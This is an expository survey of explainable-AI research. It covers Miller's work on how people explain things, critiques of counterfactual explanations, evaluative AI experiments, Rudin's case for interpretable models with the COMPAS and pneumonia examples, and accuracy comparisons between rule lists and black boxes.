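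This creates a difficulty when a model has learned only associations. Anna's missed payments did cause the bank's decision, in the sense that she would have had enough points without them. But if she asks why missed payments count at all, the true answer is statistical: past borrowers who had missed payments repaid less often. She may well find that unsatisfying, but the model provides no better answer.

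Tania Lombrozo found that people also prefer explanations with fewer causes, a preference that is harder to defend. She described patients whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate ones. Without information about how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. Many still did so when her figures made the pair more likely, and they chose the pair only when it was much more likely.

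### Explanations as conversation

Miller's last main finding is that explanation is social. Hilton treated it as a kind of conversation, subject to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk: say what you believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. Participants had to explain the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some believed the partner already knew about George's character, while others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to give whichever cause they thought the partner did not know.

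Irrelevant details can also lead people to give less weight to relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about him, people predicted better grades if he studied 3 hours and worse grades if he studied 31. The effect disappeared in a later study where participants were told the facts had been picked at random, so people had apparently assumed that anything they were told must matter. A chart of 30 feature attributions could likewise lead people to give less weight to the few important ones.

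Most of these studies concern everyday events and human behaviour. Miller relied partly on an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human traits to machines and therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from machines as from people. The argument is plausible but needs testing for each sort of system, and Miller accepted that his findings would not suit every application. Researchers still build on his work. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), for example, uses his account to study how art historians might work with explanations of image models.

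### What counterfactual explanations take for granted

The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed seem to fit these findings well. "You would have got the loan if you had earned £5,000 more" contrasts a refusal with an approval, selects one cause and takes one sentence. But in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argued that such a statement helps the applicant only if several unstated assumptions hold.

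One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. In their example, an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. Suppose the lender mentions only income, and the applicant leaves a job of two years for one that pays $10,000 more. If the lender always trades income against time in a job at that rate, the lost two years are worth $20,000 of income, and the lender refuses again. If the applicant had stayed, three more months and a $2,500 raise would have been enough.

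The scaling that Wachter and colleagues suggested for comparing changes is also a problem, because it depends on the lender's data. One lender might treat a year in the job as equal to $5,000 of income, while another with different customers treats it as equal to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for that person. Advice that makes sense for getting credit may also be bad overall, for example if it keeps someone in a job with poor health insurance.

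Finally, whether a counterfactual helps an applicant depends on the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a new rule. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. A model might also favour people who have spent two to four years in a job but not those who have spent five, so an applicant who waits too long would miss the range. And someone who learns how to qualify for a loan may discover that it carries a high interest rate, and that a cheaper loan would have required quite different changes.

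Barocas and colleagues compared counterfactuals with the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Anna's income is above average, so her notice would list missed payments. A counterfactual program that looks for something she can still change would recommend earning £5,000 more. That advice is correct, but it hides what counted most against her. A counterfactual could hide the role of race in the same way, leaving people to believe that the outcome had been within their control.

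To give each applicant suitable advice, a lender would have to know about their health, family and plans, which few people would want a lender to know. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, but this would gradually reveal the model it wants to keep secret. These are mainly objections to counterfactuals as advice. Anyone with access to the model can still run it to check the narrower claim that a given change to the input would have changed the output.

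### Persuasion in place of description

Miller's programme also risks favouring persuasive explanations over descriptive ones, a distinction Herman (2017) drew in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows. If it is a decision tree, for example, no other tree of that size matches the model better. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. By this definition, even an explanation simplified to make it easier to read is persuasive.

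*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* raised the worry that judging explanations by people's reactions favours persuasive ones. Herman shared it and described how the bias could spread. People trust explanations that match what they already believe, so a method can score well when its explanations match a user's mistaken beliefs. Journals publish the methods with the best scores, and other researchers copy them. Herman had no data to show that this was happening, but Lombrozo's result suggests that the bias could lead to explanations that are simpler than the truth.

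Miller wrote that if the goal is to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. That is hard to reconcile with wanting people to trust a system only when it deserves it. Some of his other findings can be applied without misleading anyone. If Anna asks about Ben, telling her about the difference in income is relevant, brief and entirely faithful to the model. But people also prefer simple causes to likely ones, and satisfying that preference can require saying something false.

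Herman proposed that researchers first fit the most faithful explanation possible, say a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then cut it to 10 levels for human readers. Comparing the two trees would show how much fidelity was lost. The alternative was to include the user's expectations in the formula that the program optimises, with an adjustable weight, so that the concession to users was at least visible. Herman admitted that finding out what users expect would be expensive and that it would be easy to miss something.

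### Evaluative AI

Miller later saw a problem with contrastive explanation itself. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he asked readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thought most decision-support tools behaved like Bluster. Their explanations for recommending A rather than B give reasons for A and against B, but never the case for B. He called this persuasive, and instead proposed "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence.

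In his example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program narrows these to three without choosing among them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the other two.

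Miller cited Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best performers settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Miller limited his proposal to fairly important decisions that a person has time to consider and must answer for. It could help a loan officer with a difficult case, but it was not meant for a bank that decides thousands of applications automatically. It also would not tell Anna why the bank had refused her.

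Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to a controlled test. They asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction. The measure of evidence was

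log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)],

where *x* is a feature of the house and *h* a price band. If, say, 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others are well built, good construction counts as log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price.

| What people saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the model's answer when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
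| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong, or right but unsure. People using evaluative AI did slightly better on it and took no longer.

The result depends on the choice of houses, though. Le and colleagues picked twelve, and the model was wrong about six. Seeing all the evidence made people about 21 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong prediction and about 7 points more likely to reject a right one. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price, showing all the evidence would increase the number of correct answers only if the model was wrong more than about 24% of the time. With a more accurate model than that, people might do better with the recommendation. The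 evidence could also mislead people. In a second experiment, in which people also explained their choices, everyone who saw all the evidence for one house chose "medium", which the evidence supported, but the correct answer was "high".

Since then, researchers have developed the idea more than they have tested it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool for skin-cancer images. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the idea to interpret a long-running case study in a clinic. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing it on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing arguments and objections, so that several models could debate a hypothesis. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a related experiment in which 35 clinicians judged simulated emergencies without AI, with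 an AI summary of the information, and with a summary plus recommendations. The experiment tests whether AI should give a recommendation, but not Miller's full proposal.

The most direct recent trial is *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), in which 290 participants in Britain decided whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported their answer. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation in one of three forms, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The trial measured how well people distinguished cases with the theme from cases without it and, separately, how readily they answered "present". Two people can be equally accurate but differ in that readiness. For example, suppose half the cases contain the theme. Someone who reports it in 84% of the cases where it is present and 50% of those where it is absent is right 67% of the time, and so is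 someone who reports it in 50% and 16% of those cases. The first person's mistakes are mostly false reports, while the second's are mostly missed themes. As the title indicates, the trial found equal performance and a bias that performance did not reveal, so it did not repeat the advantage that Le and colleagues had found.

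## Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Miller tried to improve what people learn from models they cannot follow. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted developers to stop using such models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her argument, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, has four premises:

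- A post-hoc explanation of a black box is bound to be wrong in some cases.
- People therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the black box it is meant to explain.
- An interpretable model is its own explanation, so it avoids this problem.
- For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

The claim about accuracy needs support from comparisons of real models. The other three claims depend on what an explanation is and what people need it for.

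### Whether a post-hoc explanation must be wrong

Rudin wrote that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." A surrogate model that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary, she argued, because the surrogate could be used instead. If the surrogate matches it only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

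Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the bank's model on 10% of applicants, or 100 out of 1,000. The bank has both outputs for every applicant, so it can find those 100 and withhold the explanation. The other 900 are harder to deal with, because the surrogate may have reached the same answer for a different reason.

The main objection to the dilemma is that an explanation can be true without being complete. Rudin herself gives an example in an appendix. Her imaginary lender refuses anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad account, anyone with at least four bad accounts, and anyone with a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments. Even if the lender had hundreds of such conditions, it could explain a refusal by citing the one that applied. That explanation would be exactly right and much shorter than the model.

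Rudin presents this as an advantage of interpretable models, but the same kind of statement could be true of a neural network. For example, "The model refuses everyone with four bad accounts" would give an applicant a sufficient reason for the refusal, although the bank would still need the network to decide about everyone else. A counterfactual explanation can also be true while describing only part of a model's behavior.

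Rudin's claim that a post-hoc explanation "must be wrong" is too strong, but such an explanation needs supporting evidence that an interpretable model does not, and that evidence can be hard to get. Anyone who reads the lender's list can see that four bad accounts always lead to refusal. With a black box, someone has to establish that this holds whatever the applicant's other features are. Twenty other yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, so a test on a sample could miss the exceptions.

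Rudin also moves too quickly from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. The bank can still measure the model's accuracy directly, so a bad explanation undermines trust in the model only if that trust was based on the explanation.

Some philosophers reply that even a false explanation can give understanding, as the idealization of a frictionless plane does in physics. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and proposes a way to separate legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations. Inaccuracy alone therefore doesn't disqualify an explanation, but Sullivan found that leading feature attributions and counterfactual explanations fall short of successful idealization. A simplification also has to preserve whatever the user wants to know. If a defendant asks whether a score depends on race, a surrogate model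 that uses race in place of age is useless, however well it predicts the score.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Rudin thought journalists had made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score, made by Northpointe (now called equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning a higher predicted risk of reoffending.

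ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of them. The regression used race, sex, age group, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years to estimate the chance of a medium or high score. Under the published coefficients, a white man aged between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend has an 18% chance of such a score. An otherwise identical black man has a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. ProPublica wrote in its main article that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

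Rudin regarded the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS, so its use of race did not prove that COMPAS used race. If a regression uses a poor measure of another factor that differs between races, it can wrongly attribute that factor's effect to race.

Age was the likely cause. Northpointe's guide printed an equation in which the score for violent reoffending changes linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, checked this by plotting scores against age. Defendants with no criminal past should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the bottom edge of the plot should have been straight, but it was curved. For the general score, they estimated that the edge fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that, on the raw scale that Northpointe converts to scores from 1 to 10.

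Rudin and colleagues described ProPublica's analysis as assuming a linear effect of age. The published regression instead sorted people into three age groups, but the objection still applies. Rudin and colleagues estimated that age alone puts a 26-year-old 0.74 points above a 44-year-old, yet the regression placed both in the middle group and treated them as the same age. Rudin (2021) noted in a set of slides that Black defendants in the county's data were younger. If they were also younger within the middle group, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

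After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. This is a weaker claim than saying it does not depend on race, and they acknowledged that only the designers could confirm their reconstruction. Northpointe later called the equation printed in the guide informal and said the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the same three researchers took this response as a sign that they had been right about age.

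ProPublica also compared COMPAS scores directly with outcomes, which required no surrogate and no knowledge of what COMPAS computes. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received medium or high scores, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received low scores. Rudin and colleagues replied that a model using only age would look just as unfair by this measure. Their reply is a reason to doubt that the gap proves COMPAS treats race improperly, but it does not eliminate the gap.

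Others rejected ProPublica's conclusion of racial bias altogether, including the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Northpointe itself also rejected it in its *Response to ProPublica*, which alleged that ProPublica's regressions were misspecified.

Rudin suggested calling results like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The 45% figure is reasonable as a summary of the scores in one county. She and her colleagues also credited ProPublica for publishing its data and code, which they needed to find the flaw. Nobody outside the company that makes it could check COMPAS in the same way.

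### Saliency maps that look alike

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two almost identical heat maps, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps show which part of the picture mattered to the network, but not how the network used it to tell a dog from a flute.

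Rudin thought saliency maps for different classes would often look alike, because the maps tend to highlight edges, and an image has the same edges whichever class the map is for. Researchers usually hid the problem by printing only the map for the correct class. A reader who sees a heat map over the dog beside the word "husky" is likely to think well of both the map and the network, though the map might look the same if the network were always wrong.

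Knowing which part of an image a network uses can still be enough to expose a fault. Rudin describes a medical network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She accepts that "even an explainable model" would have revealed this. A saliency map can therefore help when the location itself is suspicious, but it helps much less when the network uses the right part of the image and still gives the wrong answer.

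For images, Rudin preferred a network her group had built with an extra layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that represent a class. The network classifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with prototypes from different species and adding up the similarities. The explanation consists of the comparisons that produced the answer. However, a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see that two heads were matched but not why their similarity score was high.

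### Facts outside the database

Rudin's next argument concerns people who must combine a score with information the model does not use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for it themselves. Rudin suspected that many judges did not know this. Even a judge who does know cannot tell how much a serious crime should change a score of 6.

The bank's points system from the earlier example makes this easier. Anna has 30 points and needs 35, and each missed payment subtracts five. Suppose her sister offers to guarantee the loan, which the system cannot record. A loan officer who thinks the guarantee matters about as much as one missed payment can add five points and approve her. If a black box returned only "refuse", the officer would have nothing to compare the guarantee with.

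This argument favours points systems over some other interpretable models. Rudin's best-known alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A judge can immediately see which factors the list omits, but it has no points scale for weighing them.

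In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, emphasising that the score was only advisory and that judges could discount it. Rudin and colleagues answered that a judge who does not understand a score can hardly adjust it sensibly. The judge may ignore the score, which makes it useless, or more or less accept it, which makes it more than advisory. They did not test whether judges adjust a transparent score any better.

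### Mistakes in data entry

A long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. Rudin put the number of factors in COMPAS at more than 130 and assumed that clerks enter 1% of them wrongly. With 130 factors and independent errors, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin wrote only "more than 1 out of every 2" in her paper, but in her slides for the Philadelphia Fed she used 137 factors and gave 75%.

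The company, equivant, disputes the number of factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it says that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. Both counts may be right, since one input can combine several answers. The printed equation for the violence score has five inputs, three of which are subscales that together draw on 26 questionnaire items.

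| Entries that can affect the score | Forms with at least one mistake, at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's original figure) | 73% |
| 26 (items behind the violence score) | 23% |
| 6 (inputs, according to the company) | 6% |
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences, as in the rule list) | 3% |

The 1% is an assumption. Real errors probably cluster, because a careless clerk makes several on the same form, so the same average number of errors would fall on fewer forms. Many errors would also make no difference to the final decision.

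The argument is about how many inputs a model has and whether it is secret. Typing errors increase with the number of inputs, so a public formula with 130 terms would have just as many, and even a neural network would have few if it took only three inputs. Secrecy makes an error harder to find and harder to prove important. Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, describes how a parole board turned down a Mr Rodríguez on the basis of an erroneous COMPAS score. With a short public formula, he could have recalculated the score himself.

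### Why black boxes persist

Rudin argues that black boxes are popular partly because companies profit from them. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but hardly for three rules that a judge can memorise, even though the rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. The company also does not suffer the consequences of its mistakes, such as a typing error that keeps someone in prison.

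COMPAS fits this account particularly well. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it, so it seems to be a black box only because it is secret.

Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would game a public score. Rudin answers that a good score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. That is a fair standard, but existing scores do not always meet it. Lipton observed that borrowers can raise their credit scores just by asking for a higher credit limit.

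Another obstacle is effort. The program behind Rudin's three rules, called CORELS, searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the life of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Points systems are also difficult to build. If each of ten features can be given any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21¹⁰ possible systems, or about 17 trillion. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build one by hand. Developers also need to know the subject well enough to decide which constraints make sense, and many organisations have nobody with the right training.

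Many scientists believe that black boxes find hidden patterns that simpler models would miss. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. Whether it does, she says, depends on the developer's skill in choosing a form flexible enough to fit the data but simple enough to follow.

### Two proposals for regulation

Rudin expected that overcoming the first obstacle, profit, would require a change in policy. She doubted that a legal right to an explanation would be enough, because it was unclear whether the European rules required an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

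Rudin's stronger proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when such a model existed could count as false advertising. A government or charity could replace the lost licence income by paying developers a lump sum for a model and releasing it to the public. She conceded that too broad a ban might lead companies to stop working on problems where machine learning could do some good.

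Under Rudin's weaker proposal, an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth the loss of transparency, and sellers would at least have to try interpretable methods.

Both proposals share a weakness because the seller has a reason not to look very hard for an interpretable model. Rudin complains that researchers make their own methods look better by tuning competing methods poorly, and a company could do the same. She thinks the fear of criticism would prevent this, but critics would need the company's data to show that a better interpretable model exists. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as interpretable in each field, because Rudin rejects any general definition.

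Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, endorses a recent article by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who repeats Rudin's dilemma and says legislators could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

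### Whether testing is enough

Rudin assumes that people need to understand a model before they rely on it for an important decision. Researchers had debated this a year before her paper in *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), at a symposium of the machine-learning conference NIPS. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that interpretability was unnecessary as long as models were tested carefully. Drugs are accepted on similar grounds, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve drugs after trials in stages. Rich Caruana replied that people can find some faults in a test only if they can interpret the model, and he cited a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

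Caruana's example is strong because the model's predictions about asthmatic patients would have looked accurate on any set of past cases, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. LeCun's comparison with drugs holds only if the hospital runs an actual trial, using the model to decide who gets treatment and watching what happens. Such a trial would probably have revealed the fault, but only after harming some patients, whereas reading the model could have revealed it beforehand.

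Philosophers of medicine are divided. Some agree with LeCun that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, reliable results can matter more than an explanation of them. Insisting on interpretability may even be a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that favoring accuracy may itself be the lethal prejudice. A system benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output, so a more accurate model could do less good if doctors ignore or misunderstand it. This argument would justify giving up some accuracy, which goes further than Rudin's claim that developers seldom have to. It also depends on how people behave with real systems, which experiments would have to show.

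### Large language models

Rudin still held her view in 2023, when she told Quanta Magazine that trusting a prediction requires understanding how all the computations work. In health care, for example, a doctor needs to know whether a model applies to the patient.

In 2026 Rudin co-wrote a position paper with Moshkovitz and colleagues. They still prefer interpretable models "when feasible" but add that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable form. For those systems, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. This limits where her original argument applies but doesn't contradict it, since she had written in 2018 that some applications might require a black box, though she had not yet come across a high-stakes one that did.

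Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that language models have removed the choice between interpretable models and black boxes in many domains, since "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." That is true of systems that have to read letters and case files, but the choice remains when a bank scores loans from a dozen recorded facts or a court predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are the cases Rudin mainly had in mind.

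For systems that do need a language model, Leonelli proposes having a separate model make the decision. In a claim for benefits, the language model would read the documents and fill in items such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then work out whether the claimant is eligible. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any link in it. If the items were inconsistent, the network would send a question back to the language model. But a misread income that was consistent with the other items would go unnoticed, and Leonelli regards the translation from text into variables as the least certain part of the design.

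## Comparisons of accuracy between interpretable and black-box models

Rudin's case against black boxes depends heavily on her claim that replacing them would seldom reduce accuracy. Many researchers assumed the opposite. DARPA's call for work on explainable AI included a chart in which the more accurate methods were harder to explain, but Rudin noted that the chart used no data and its axes had no units. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim was strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She wrote that neural networks and other complex methods often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a rule list.

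### Three rules against COMPAS

Cynthia Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm found in the Broward County records, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It therefore predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old woman with the same record.

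In the CORELS formula, a rule list's score is its training error plus λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a three-rule list that misclassifies 34% of the training cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A ten-rule list that misclassifies 30% fits the training data better but scores 0.40, which is worse.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared their rule lists with COMPAS using ten-fold cross-validation on 6,907 records. They set λ, the penalty for each rule, at 0.005. With about 6,200 training records, an extra rule therefore had to correct at least 31 predictions to be included. The resulting lists had three or four rules and correctly predicted about 66.5% of test cases on average. COMPAS correctly predicted about 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. A list that used only age and prior offences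 did about as well.

Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other algorithms and found no significant differences in accuracy. These included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are too complicated to follow. All the algorithms used the same 13 yes-or-no facts about age, sex and criminal history. The result shows that more complex models gained nothing from those facts, but a black box with more information might have done better. COMPAS had more information, but according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, so a stronger black box may be possible.

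The rule list also produced about the same racial gap as COMPAS, with more false predictions of arrest among black defendants. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. Being able to see how the list produces this gap does not make the list fair.

### Untrained people and a two-feature model

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, and so were people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. About 48% of these defendants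 reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

The experiment made the task easier than it is in court, because participants saw only a few useful facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result. People were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. People did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases. For violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, people were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it. COMPAS and the logistic regression both reached 89%, the same accuracy as always predicting no violent crime.

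A better test is whether a model ranks people correctly by risk. In data from a south-western state, Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an established questionnaire score and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression. This supports Rudin, since the simple model beat the established score. But the regression ranked people better with 15 facts than with five, so a very short rule list can lose accuracy by leaving out useful information.

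### The pneumonia model

The asthma case that Lipton and Caruana used in their arguments comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but that the misleading rule about asthma came to light in a rule-learning program trained on the same kind of records. The rule was misleading because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care.

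The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women had also received special care, for instance, a network could have learned to send them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural networks. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

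Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, which a doctor can view on a graph. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, and each pair has its own heat map. The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and the model had 56 terms. A second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, used 3,956 features and training data from nearly 200,000 patients.

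| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model also learned to treat asthma as protective, but this time a doctor could see the term and set it to zero or redraw its graph. The graphs showed similarly suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns that the original project had missed.

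Repairing the model would probably lower its measured accuracy, because the test patients had received the same special care as the training patients. An accuracy table therefore understates the value of being able to read the model. The readmission result is a weaker case for interpretability, since that model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the most important terms for one patient at a time, but nobody could work through the whole model in the way Lipton's simulatability requires.

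### Credit and clinical predictions

In 2018 FICO asked contest entrants to explain a black box trained on applications for home-equity credit. Rudin's team at Duke submitted an interpretable model instead, after finding that it predicted repayment about as well as the black boxes they tried.

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues published a systematic review of studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, the review found inconclusive evidence that machine learning was better, and many weaknesses in how researchers had built and tested the models. These findings give reason to doubt the claimed gains, but they do not show that the two approaches are equally accurate. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical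 Prediction Modelling*, a viewpoint from November 2025, still describes the gains on tabular clinical data as inconsistent. The gains depend on factors such as the number of patients and how nonlinear the true relationships are. The viewpoint recommends improving the data before turning to more complex models.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Whether the remaining few per cent matter depends on the decision the model is used for.

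### The Rashomon set

There is also a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well on some problems. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

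A points system shows why the size of this set matters. Suppose a bank wants to subtract a whole number of points for each missed payment. If only values between 4.2 and 4.8 give nearly the best predictions, rounding to 4 or 5 will reduce accuracy. If any value between 3.5 and 5.5 predicts about as well, the bank can use either 4 or 5.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) applies similar reasoning to whole models. If simple models are spread widely enough among complex ones, every complex model has a simple one close to it, so a large enough set of good models must include some simple ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise enlarges this set of good models, called the Rashomon set. When outcomes depend partly on chance, as rearrest does, the fine detail in a complex model mostly fits chance patterns in the training data.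 The designer then has to use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

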